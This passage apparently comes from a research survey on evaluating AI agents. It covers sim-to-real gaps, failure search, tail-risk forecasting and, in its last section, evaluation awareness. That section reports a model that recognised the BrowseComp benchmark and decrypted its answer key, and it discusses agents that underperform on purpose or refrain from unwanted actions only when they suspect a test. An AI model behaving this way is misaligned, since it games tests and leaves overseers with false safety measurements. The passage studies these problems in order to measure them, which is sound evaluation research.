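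A sandbox runs working software on made-up data, as τ-bench does with its shop. It keeps a consistent record, so a refund made in step three is still there in step seven. Evaluators can reset it after each attempt, let the agent make mistakes without causing real harm, and skip ahead in time. *SimuHome* (2025), a simulated house full of smart devices, jumps to the moment when a scheduled command should have taken effect. However, a sandbox takes work to build and contains only the complications its builders thought of. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), imitation websites offer few page designs and a narrow range of interactions.

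Recordings of a live service add real content to a simulated environment, including odd formatting and errors. *AgentHeal* (2026) supplements a sandbox with recordings of 180 real obstacles, such as dead links and paywalled articles, from 121 web hosts because synthetic pages lack the messiness of live sites. Every agent gets the same recording, but it contains no responses to requests that nobody made during recording.

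A live service can respond to any request, and it gives an agent fewer signs that it is in a test. But it changes from day to day, may block automated visitors, and processes real refunds even when the agent issues them by mistake. *X2Real* (2026) lists further complications with physical equipment: sensor noise, contact between objects, control delays and the effects of particular hardware. The number of robots and rooms also limits how many attempts are possible, and differences in equipment make it hard for one laboratory to reproduce another's results.

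### Replaying live services

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) contains 750 tasks made from recordings of live services on 121 servers. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools such as databases and file stores. For each task, an agent first reached a goal on the live servers, and a language model then extracted from the log the effects that any solution must produce. Other agents attempted the task three times on the recording and passed if they produced those effects every time. The best of 24 models solved 51% of the tasks.

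The replay returns a stored result when an agent's call closely matches a recorded one, and an error otherwise. If the recording contains a search for an order by its number, an agent handling a return that searches by email address would get an error, even if the live service would have found the order. Replay therefore tends to produce false failures. Human reviewers checked all 750 results of one model and agreed with about 95% of the passes, but only 74% of the grades overall. Since that model passed about half of the tasks, the reviewers must have disputed roughly half of its failures. Calls missing from the recording are only one possible reason, because the grader is strict in other ways too.

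Replay is useful because live services change quickly. Kamiński and colleagues repeated 246 of the recorded sequences on the live servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33% gave the same result as before. Nearly all the others still worked but returned something different. A further 320 calls failed for reasons the researchers could not determine. Developer tools gave the same result 90% of the time, compared with 19–25% for scholarly and government sources that rank search results. An agent's score in a live test would therefore depend on the date and on the topics of its tasks, unless the evaluator kept updating the expected results. These figures don't measure how much agents' success rates would change, because a task can have a new answer without becoming harder, as when an agent looks up an exchange rate on a different day.

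### Archived and live websites

Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark, uses saved portions of real websites, so an agent can only follow the route that a person took when making the task. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 of its tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. The paper introduced a replacement, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and had people judge every attempt. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%, while four other agents each succeeded on about 30%.

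Developers had been reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, an older benchmark. WebVoyager also uses live sites, so a move from saved pages to live ones doesn't explain the drop, which came at least partly from differences in the tasks and the grading. A simple agent that ran a Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from the new benchmark. WebVoyager's automatic grader also tended to accept agents' false claims of success. To isolate the effect of saved pages, an evaluator would need to run the same agent on the same tasks on both the archived site and the live one.

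Some researchers compare website copies directly with the originals. For *WebAnything* (2026), three people compared copies of 14 pages from five sites with the historical originals, without knowing which system had made each copy, and also rated differences that could matter to an agent. Such a check can reveal a missing button, but it can't show whether agents succeed equally often on the copy and the original.

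Tests on live sites also leave out some of the difficulties of ordinary use. Xue and colleagues excluded sites with strong bot protection, started each agent on the right website, and told it not to use Google Search. An agent in ordinary use may have to find the site first and may then be blocked. *TimeWarp* (2026) predicts that anti-bot measures will become more restrictive, which would make live testing even harder. Because sites change, comparing a new agent fairly with an old one may require rerunning both. Kapoor and colleagues paid between $171 and $1,610 for a single run of Online-Mind2Web with some of their stronger set-ups.

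### When a simulated pass fails in a real home

Zhan and colleagues gave the same commands to SimuHome, a simulator, and to a real home with smart lights, and pointed a camera at the lights. The 240 trials in the main comparison followed fixed scripts, so the results concern the environment and not an agent's decisions.

The researchers first checked whether the camera could tell a lit lamp from an unlit one in the room's current light. If it couldn't, they recorded no verdict, because counting missing evidence as agreement would overstate the simulator's accuracy. Changing daylight spoiled several sessions.

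They defined two measures. Verdict fidelity is the chance that the simulator and the home give the same verdict on a trial:

verdict fidelity = P(simulator verdict = home verdict)

False clearance risk is the chance that a trial fails in the home after passing in the simulator:

false clearance risk = P(home fails | simulator passes)

The simulator passed all 240 trials on every check. The home's results depended on the check:

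| Check | Failures in the home | Verdict fidelity | False clearance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| State has updated when the command returns | 240 | 0% | 100% |
| Software reports the right state at a set moment | 20 | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Camera shows the right state at a set moment | 42 | 82.5% | 17.5% |
| State is right once everything has settled | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The two measures add up to 100% here only because the simulator never failed a trial. Suppose another simulator passes 80 of 100 trials and fails the other 20. In the home, 8 of the 80 trials it passed fail, and 15 of the 20 it failed succeed. Its false clearance risk is 8/80, or 10%, but its verdict fidelity is only (72 + 5)/100, or 77%. It is too strict overall, but its passes are fairly safe to rely on.

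All 42 failures on camera came from switching lights off. In five trials of a pilot with a single light, Zhan and colleagues checked it a tenth of a second after the off command. Each time, the light was still visibly on but later went out. Someone going to bed wouldn't call this delay a failure, but an agent that checks the light straight after its command might report a fault or send the command again.

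Other faults lasted longer. After someone switched a television on by hand, the home's software kept reporting it as off, for about 160 seconds or more in the two cases with clear timing. A door sensor recorded 85 changes from 20 cycles of opening and closing. An agent that relied on these reports could make the wrong decision well after the equipment had settled.

Zhan and colleagues also ran 32 trials with a live agent that planned its own actions. All 32 passed in SimuHome, but 12 failed the camera check and 4 failed the check on reported state. None failed once the lights had settled. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from the scripted trials, because the researchers timed the checks from the agent's last action. A paired comparison also requires the agent to carry out the intended scenario, and two custom-built harnesses did so in only 52–88% of simulated runs. One of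 them reached 100% after the researchers changed its model and provider.

### Choosing when to check

Timing also affected a result in SimuHome. In one group of tasks, a person describes a discomfort and the agent has to work out which device to adjust. GPT-4.1 often set lights to change over two or three seconds, although its instructions called for immediate changes. The grader checked the brightness at once and failed the attempt because it was still wrong. When the researchers allowed a three-second delay, GPT-4.1's success rate on these tasks rose from 44% to 62%. GPT-4.1-mini had scored 62% without the delay, so its apparent 18-point advantage may have been largely due to timing.

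Whether those early failures were false fails depends on the purpose of the test. The agent did disobey an instruction, but most people would accept a light that takes three seconds to brighten. Checking early made the agent look worse in SimuHome, while in the real home it revealed delays that had not appeared in the simulator. The time of the check is therefore one of the task's conditions, and an evaluator should set it according to when a person or another device will rely on the result.

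### Predicting which passes will fail

If simulated passes fail in regular ways, a limited number of physical trials may show which ones to distrust. Zhan and colleagues grouped their earlier trials by the check, by whether the command switched a light on or off, and by the chain of devices involved. If k of the n passes in a group had failed in the home, they estimated the group's risk as

(k + ½) / (n + 1)

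The added terms stop a small group from producing an estimate of exactly zero or one. For example, no failures in 20 trials gives an estimated risk of 2.4%. The researchers locked these estimates before testing them on a new arrangement, in which a door sensor switched a lamp. The passes in this test came from the home's real control software connected to virtual devices, not from SimuHome.

The researchers scored the predictions by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. Lower is better. These are the scores for failures visible to the camera:

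| Prediction method | First test (36 trials) | Second test (96 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Past failure rates by chain of devices and timing | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Past delays of each device and command | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Locked risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Knowing the overall failure rate in advance and predicting it for every trial would have scored 0.157 in the first test and 0.219 in the second. The locked profile did better both times, so its predictions reflected which trials were risky as well as how common failures were. It also beat predictions based on failure rates by chain and timing in all eleven sessions.

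A simple record of each device's past delays did much better still in the second test, where the researchers controlled the room's light with curtains. In the first test, which used natural light, the profile scored better than the record, but three sessions were too few to show which is more accurate. The eleven wins are also weaker evidence than they seem, because six of the eight sessions in the second test produced identical results in all 12 trials, making them closer to repeats of one session than to separate tests.

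All the evidence for prediction comes from one home and one arrangement of devices. Zhan and colleagues repeated other parts of the study at two more sites, with 200 trials, and found no false clearances. The switches at those sites reported a new state only after the device had confirmed it. The cameras couldn't time events of less than a second, so the check that had found the 42 failures was inconclusive. A risk profile from one home may therefore be useless in another with different equipment.

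### Two simulators that agree

An evaluator without physical equipment might cross-check one simulator against another. Zhan and colleagues compared results from two smart-home simulators, SimuHome and S5-HES, with stored results from 160 physical trials. S5-HES advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so it could not evaluate 40 trials in which the check came sooner than that. Both simulators passed all of the other 120, including 21 in which the camera had shown a failure.

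Relying on SimuHome alone gave a false clearance risk of 30/160, or 18.8%. Requiring a pass in both simulators reduced it to 21/120, or 17.5%. S5-HES detected no failures, and the reduction came entirely from dropping the 40 trials it couldn't evaluate.

Agreement between tests is reassuring only if the tests could be wrong in different ways. Two copies of a shop's order system built from the same documentation would probably both lack the real system's duplicate records and outages. The returns agent could then pass on both copies only because those problems are missing.

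### How well simulations rank robots

Robotics researchers have compared simulation with reality more often, usually to choose between policies, the programs that turn a robot's camera images and instructions into movements. Most report a Pearson correlation, r, which measures how closely the simulated and real success rates follow a straight line, with 1 being a perfect fit.

*RoboWorld* (2026) uses a neural network to generate what a robot's cameras would show after each movement. Across eight policies, its results had a correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with those on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. The whole comparison took 100 hours on one type of graphics processor. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks, with several levels of unfamiliar conditions. These results are strong, but eight policies is a small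 sample, and by a standard approximation the 95% interval around 0.989 runs from about 0.94 to 0.998.

With five policies, the uncertainty is much larger. *BWM* (2026) lists correlations from 0.483 to 0.986 for six simulators. The same approximation gives an interval of 0.70 to 0.999 for BWM's own correlation of 0.978, so the order of the best simulators means little. The comparison was also with another simulator, RoboTwin, so a high correlation shows that two simulations agree. The smart-home results suggest that such agreement is weak evidence about the physical world.

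Real-world results are noisy too. *PolaRiS* (2025) compared six real scenes with simulated versions and ran each policy 20 times in each real scene. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 27% to 73%. Pooling the scenes narrows the interval but hides differences between them.

Correlation also ignores errors that affect every policy in the same way. Suppose three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time on real robots, and 60%, 70% and 80% of the time in simulation. The correlation is 1, yet the simulation halves every failure rate. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used 20 starting positions for each of four tasks and reported strong correlations, but scores were slightly higher in simulation. A developer could use such a simulator to choose the better policy, but would need real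 trials to measure how often that policy fails.

*SimFoundry* (2026) adds a measure of ranking mistakes, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it finds the largest gap in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these gaps over all policies. Suppose policies A, B and C succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time in real tests. If the simulation swaps B and C, the result is (0 + 5 + 5)/3, or 3.3 points. If it reverses the whole order, the result is (25 + 20 + 25)/3, or 23.3 points. The measure penalises serious mistakes more than swaps between near-ties, but it does not show which tasks a policy fails.

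### Equal totals with different failures

An agent can get the same total score in two tests but fail different tasks. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that help people wearing smart glasses. A wearer might ask the agent to add the tortillas they are using to an online grocery cart, and the agent has to identify the product from first-person video. In the offline setting, the agent receives the whole recording before it starts, while in the online setting it receives the video eight seconds at a time as it works. Both settings use the same simulated websites, so the comparison measures the effect of when the video arrives, not of moving from simulated to live sites.

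The model qwen3.5-27b passed 83 of 200 tasks offline and 82 online, but the outcomes differed on 53 tasks. It passed 27 tasks only offline and 26 only online. A developer who used the offline results to decide which tasks to leave to a person would still give the agent 27 of the 118 tasks it failed online.

Some or even all of these changes could be luck, because each task had only one run in each setting. If an agent's chance of success on a task is p, two runs under identical conditions will have different outcomes with probability

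2p(1 − p)

If these chances were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, two runs of the same test would differ on about a third of the tasks, or 67 of 200. So the 53 changes are not enough to show that the model's failure boundary moved.

The results of all six main models suggest a real difference more strongly. In the 15 tasks where later video showed that an earlier choice no longer fitted the request, moving from offline to online turned 17 passes into failures and 7 failures into passes, counting each model's result on each task separately. In the 28 tasks where the agent could ask the wearer which object they meant, 15 passes became failures and 25 failures became passes. These opposite changes nearly cancel in the average success rates, which were 64.2% offline and 63.4% online. With so few tasks, the pattern could still be chance, and an evaluator would have to repeat each task several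 times in both settings to find out.

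## Searching for failures instead of sampling them

An agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of failing in a suite of 1,000, so an evaluator who sees no failures there can't distinguish it from an agent that never fails. For the returns agent, the rare failure might be a refund to a stranger. In a failure search, the evaluator picks conditions that seem likely to cause such failures, so the share of tests the agent fails no longer estimates its failure rate.

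Researchers developed these methods on simulated robots, cars and aircraft before applying them to language models.

### Why random testing misses rare failures

An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs roughly 3/p random tests, where p is the agent's chance of failing each one. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that this can be more attempts than it took to train the agent. They tested neural networks that controlled a simulated humanoid or car. The humanoid had to stay standing from a random starting pose, and the typical agent fell once in about 110,000 attempts. A 95% chance of seeing a fall would therefore take about 330,000 random attempts, more than the 300,000 used in training. A tester who stopped after 10,000 would see no falls about 91% of the time.

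Uesato and colleagues chose their tests using a learned failure predictor, a second network that estimates from the starting conditions how likely the agent is to fail. The predictor needs many examples of failure to learn from, and the finished agent rarely fails, so they trained the predictor on records of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fell much more often. To search for a failure, they drew a batch of random starting poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell.

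With the predictor, the median humanoid agent fell within 33 attempts on average, compared with 110,000 under random testing, and the median driving agent crashed within 5 instead of 1,000. The humanoid search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, while random testing took 77 hours. A simpler search, which reused the poses that had made the agent fall during training, typically needed about 10,000 attempts. It found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, because that agent had learned to handle those poses.

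The predictor's probabilities can be inaccurate as long as it ranks the dangerous conditions near the top. But it relies on weak and finished agents failing in related ways, so it could miss a fault that appeared only late in training.

*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar mismatch, where the predictor comes from a different agent than the one under test. Its method corrects the predictor as results arrive, retraining it when many tests are possible and adjusting the weights in a mixture of models when they aren't. It also draws a fixed share of tests from ordinary conditions, so the search can still reach failures the predictor has missed. This safeguard is slow. If 10% of the tests are ordinary and the missed failure occurs in one in 10,000 ordinary cases, finding it takes 100,000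 tests on average.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. Engineers used it early on to test collision-avoidance software for aircraft. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) sets out the general method. The evaluator supplies a simulator, a set of failure states, and a range of disturbances with the probability of each. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk. The failure states are collisions with a pedestrian, and the disturbances are the pedestrian's movements and errors in the car's sensors.

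At each time step, a search program picks a disturbance, the simulator applies it, and the car reacts. The run ends when the car hits the pedestrian or time runs out. A run without a collision gets a large penalty. Leaving aside optional hints that speed up the search, a run with a collision gets a score of

score = log P(a₁) + log P(a₂) + … + log P(aₖ)

where a₁ to aₖ are the disturbances before the collision. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the highest score goes to the collision that needs the least unlikely series of disturbances. The search program improves its choices over many runs by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by the score. It will prefer a collision caused by ordinary walking and a small sensor error to one that requires the pedestrian to leap into the road.

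If the search finds the true maximum, no other single path to failure is more likely. Koren and colleagues describe this as a bound on the likelihood of failures, but it only limits the probability of each individual path. The total probability of failure is at least that of the reported path and can be much higher. Suppose the most likely path has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 other paths each have a probability of one in two million. The total chance of failure is then about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the probability of the reported path.

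Even the bound on single paths can be wrong. The search may settle on a path that is better than its close variants and miss a more likely one elsewhere, and its probabilities depend on how accurate the models of the pedestrian and the sensors are. This second problem would be worse for the returns agent. A shop could estimate how often its database times out or contains a duplicate order, but it would struggle to assign a probability to each way a customer might word a complaint.

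### Rechecking failures in a detailed simulator

Reinforcement learning can take thousands of runs, which may require too much computation in a detailed simulator. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for failures in a simulator that needs less computation, then rechecked them in a detailed one. Replaying the same disturbances can miss failures, because a small difference in how the car moves can turn a collision into a near miss even though a similar collision remains possible.

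They therefore started the detailed simulator shortly before the end of the recorded failure and had the search program look for a collision from there. Once it found one, they moved the starting point further back and searched again, until they had a path to a collision from the beginning. If they moved the starting point back five times in a row without finding a collision, they rejected the original failure as spurious.

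Some failures disappear in the detailed simulator because they came from the simpler one's shortcuts. In one comparison, the simpler simulator updated every half-second and the detailed one every tenth of a second. At its starting speed, the car travels 5.6 metres in half a second. If it can react only once in that distance, it may hit a pedestrian it would have avoided with five chances to brake.

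| Shortcut in the cheap simulator | Steps in the cheap simulator | Further steps in the detailed one | Steps when searching only the detailed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less frequent updates | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filtering of noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| Simplified perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

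The two-stage search always needed fewer steps in the detailed simulator. But in the first three cases it took more steps in total, so it saves computation only if steps in the simpler simulator take much less of it. Starting the detailed search with what the search program had learned in the simpler simulator reduced the detailed steps further, to 2,750 in one case. In other trials, a search with this head start found no failure where a fresh search found one. The car followed a simple braking rule, which is probably easier to find failures in than full driving software.

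Rechecking removes false alarms, but it can't recover failures that the simpler simulator never produced, such as the delays in switching off real lights that SimuHome lacked. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that steering the search towards failures found in the simpler simulator could make it miss others. They accept this because they want to find likely, instructive failures and do not try to estimate the total probability of failure.

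### Testing whether a language agent's failure recurs

A language-model agent's failure can also disappear when the task changes. If the returns agent finishes its calculations but never saves the refund report, the cause may be specific to that task, or the agent may make the same mistake on many others. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automatically tests which is the case.

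The system starts with a benchmark task that the agent has failed and builds a new version with its own environment, grader and reference solution. The grader has to pass the reference solution and fail a run in which the agent does nothing. A language model then checks the task for shortcuts, missing instructions and leaked answers. If the agent fails the new task, the language model reads the log and proposes a cause. The system then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject, the data or the file format. In the unsaved report example, a sibling might require the agent to run a database query and save the result in a different format. The same agent attempts the siblings, and the language model judges whether the agent makes the same mistake.

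Huang and colleagues ran the system on 22 combinations of model and harness, starting from 14 tasks in 10 benchmarks. It produced 347 environments and 1,244 explained failures, though one attempt can contain several. Of 239 proposed explanations, 119 reached the sibling stage:

| Result on sibling tasks | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Error recurred in at least two-thirds of them | 20 |
| Error recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
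| Error never recurred | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

About half of the 94 explanations with enough tests never recurred, and only about a fifth recurred consistently. An evaluator who read the original logs and trusted every explanation would have overestimated how many general faults the agents had.

The categories are rough because they can rest on as few as three siblings. An error with a 50% chance of appearing in each sibling would be absent from all three one time in eight. But the agent typically attempted each sibling three times, and an error counted as present if it occurred in any attempt, so an error that appears in only 30% of attempts would show up in about two-thirds of siblings.

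Building valid tasks was difficult. In 1,451 rounds of construction, the automatic checks rejected 349 candidates and the reviewing model rejected another 638, most often because an agent could have passed by taking a shortcut. Six of 20 accepted environments checked by hand still had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format, which puts the true share of faulty environments between about 15% and 52%. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, built the tasks, reviewed them, explained the failures and judged whether they recurred, so Caban's warning about shared biases applies here too.

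Huang and colleagues compared the system's descriptions of 961 failures with a fixed list of eight categories. The category for incomplete work contained 264 of the failures, which the system divided among 163 narrower groups. The narrower groups are useful to someone repairing an agent, because stopping before saving a file and planning a step without taking it need different fixes. They showed that the system's descriptions are more specific, but Huang and colleagues did not measure whether it finds more failures per dollar than random testing or another search method.

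The number of failures found is also a poor measure of an agent's reliability. Searches found 143 failures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under one harness and 37 under another, but they covered different tasks to different depths. In a subset of 16 combinations, five of the starting tasks produced about 94% of the groups of failures, because the search had explored around those five in detail and hardly at all around most of the others.

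### Turning search results into a failure rate

A search can find parts of the failure boundary, but the failure rate also depends on how often each condition occurs in use. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tests of the returns agent. Half of them involve an order paid for with two gift cards, which happens in one in 1,000 real cases, and the rest are ordinary requests.

| Type of request | Failures | Share of tests | Share of real cases | Weight |
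|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two gift cards | 25 of 50 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.002 |
| Ordinary | 0 of 50 | 50% | 99.9% | 1.998 |

The raw failure rate is 25%. Importance weighting corrects it by giving each test a weight w, which is the condition's share of real cases divided by its share of tests:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ w × c

where c is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Here that gives (25 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998) / 100 = 0.0005, or 0.05%. If two-card orders actually made up one case in 100, the same results would give about 0.5%, so a wrong figure for the condition's frequency leads directly to a wrong estimate.

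The 0.05% is also much less certain than it looks. The usual standard error for these weighted results gives a 95% interval of 0.03% to 0.07%, but it treats the ordinary failure rate as zero because the evaluator saw no ordinary failures. An agent that failed 5.8% of ordinary requests would still pass all 50 about one time in 20, so the overall rate could be nearly 6%, more than 100 times the estimate. A single ordinary failure would have raised the estimate to about 2%. To show with 95% confidence that the agent fails no more than 0.05% of ordinary requests, the evaluator would need about 6,000 ordinary tests without a failure.

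Finding a failure and estimating a failure rate therefore require different tests. An evaluator who only wants to see the agent fail should run two-card orders every time. Uesato and colleagues show that the most precise weighted estimate comes from testing each condition in proportion to its frequency multiplied by the square root of its failure probability. If ordinary requests failed once in 10,000 times and two-card orders failed half the time, only about 7% of the tests should be two-card orders.

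Estimation proved much harder in their experiments. The predictor reduced the attempts needed to find a first humanoid fall by a factor of about 3,100. It reduced the attempts needed to estimate the fall rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, by a factor of only 34, from 510,000 to 15,000. An estimate has to cover every important kind of failure, so if the predictor rates a dangerous condition as safe, the estimate will usually be too low.

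In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the same weighting to a language model's answers to one fixed request. They sample from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary repeated sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

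These rare answers matter because a single attempt usually misses them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when Angell and colleagues took its single most likely response, but it answered 74% at least once in 10,000 samples. The weights in this method are exact because both models assign a probability to every answer, but they account only for the model's randomness. To estimate a rate for deployment, an evaluator also has to know how often users send each request and how they word it. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

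Another method estimates the probability of severe responses during the search. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) score how severe each response is, for instance by its length. They keep the prompts with the most severe responses from a random sample, generate similar prompts whose responses are at least as severe, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth three times and half of the final sample passes the severity threshold, the estimated probability of passing it is 0.1³ × 0.5, or 0.05%. They applied this method to 12 models, with as few as 200 tests each.

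This kind of search requires a graded score, because a pass or fail doesn't show which passes came close to failing. The result also depends on where the first prompts come from. Eshra and colleagues generate theirs from random numbers, which makes models comparable. They warn that the probabilities don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small test

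All these methods try to produce failures during testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead use how close the model came to failing to forecast failures that have not yet happened. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. This probability can be informative even if the model has never shown that behaviour.

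Their method assumes that the probabilities for the riskiest queries grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. If p(n) is the probability for the worst of n queries,

−log p(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k come from a straight-line fit, on a suitable scale, to the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose the fit puts the worst of 100 queries at one in 10,000 and the worst of 1,000 at one in 1,000. In natural logarithms, −log p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. Two more falls of a quarter bring it to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour about 2% of the time.

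Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For the average to reach 1.7, the 28% of forecasts outside a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error in absolute terms was less than two percentage points.

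The direction of the error matters more for safety than its size. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In a separate test, the researchers forecast how often a system prompt would lead a model to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for the simpler method.

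All of these experiments drew the test queries and the larger set from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability, for any prompt, that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one example, chosen for its large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

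Error in the forecast can come from three sources. Random noise in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only a third of the time. If the trend curves instead of following the fitted line, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the small test lacks a rare, risky kind of input, the forecast will be too low. For example, if one customer in 20,000 pastes in a fake approval from a manager, a test of 1,000 conversations will probably include no such customer, while a year with 200,000 conversations will include about ten. The riskiest ordinary conversations may provide no information about how the agent handles those ten.

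Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the model so that its worst cases follow the line. They also tried this with an agent that had to cross a simple grid while avoiding rare traps, and the squared forecast error on new layouts fell by a factor of 14. The task is small and artificial, and the method is still unproven for agents that handle real software or customers. They point out that deliberately causing many severe failures can itself be dangerous, which is a good reason to forecast where possible. But if the small test lacks a risky kind of input, someone still has to search for it, and the failures they find will improve the estimated rate only if they also know how common that input is in use.

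## Tests that the agent may recognise as tests

Every method described so far assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in use. An agent that can tell the two apart, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave differently. Estimates of ability are partly protected, because recognising a test doesn't by itself enable a model to repair code. But the model can underperform on purpose or look for the answers. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, describe a case from BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 web-search problems. When ordinary searching failed, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded on two problems and tried on 16 more, too few to change its score much.

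Estimates of how often an agent takes unwanted actions can be wrong if the agent recognises the test. A returns agent that would refund a stranger can refrain whenever it suspects a test, which makes it look safe. The error can also go the other way. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, note that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

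The size of the error depends on how often the agent suspects a test and on what it does then. Let a be the share of test cases that the agent takes for tests, and b the share of real cases that it takes for tests. Let T be its rate of unwanted action when it believes it is in a test, and U its rate when it believes the case is real. If the test cases otherwise match real ones,

measured rate − real rate = (a − b) × (T − U)

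Suppose the returns agent recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real cases for tests. It refunds strangers in 1% of the cases it takes for tests and 5% of the cases it takes for real. The test will show a rate of 1.4%, but the real rate will be 4.8%. If the agent instead refunds strangers in 20% of the cases it takes for tests, the test will show 18.5% and the real rate will be 5.75%. The two rates will match if the agent is equally suspicious in both settings, or if its suspicions don't affect what it does.

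To find out whether a model recognises a test, researchers look for a signal inside it, ask it directly, or check for remarks it makes unprompted. These methods give evidence about a and b, but only experiments on behaviour can measure the difference between T and U. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) likewise distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it.

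### Asking models to spot a test

EvalDetectBench measures how well models can spot a test when asked. Li and colleagues collected 746 logs of conversations and agent runs, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Twelve models judged the logs by answering up to five two-choice questions about each one, such as whether the interaction was meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model. A log's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

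The main result is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real log, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges' AUROCs ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models.

Part of this success could come from the make-up of the collection, since chats were 76% of the evaluations but only 56% of the real logs. A judge that called every chat a test and every agent run real would score about 0.60. This is well below the weakest model's score, so the models must have used other cues too.

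The wording of the question also matters. When GPT-5.4 was asked about the motive behind logs from a small version of SWE-bench and from GDPval, a set of professional tasks, it almost never said that it was to measure the model. When it was asked where the same logs came from, it usually chose a test. Li and colleagues picked the questions separately for each judge because a fixed set lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08.

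In one experiment, every judge rated logs written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than logs written by other models. The model that wrote the log accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. An evaluator who collects real logs from several models can therefore get the judges' ranking wrong.

Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

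### Cues from the task and cues from the environment

An agent can recognise a test from a badly simulated environment or from a task that nobody would set in real life. For example, a fake manager's approval for a $50,000 refund on a pair of shoes looks like a test even if the order database is perfectly simulated. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separated these two kinds of cue.

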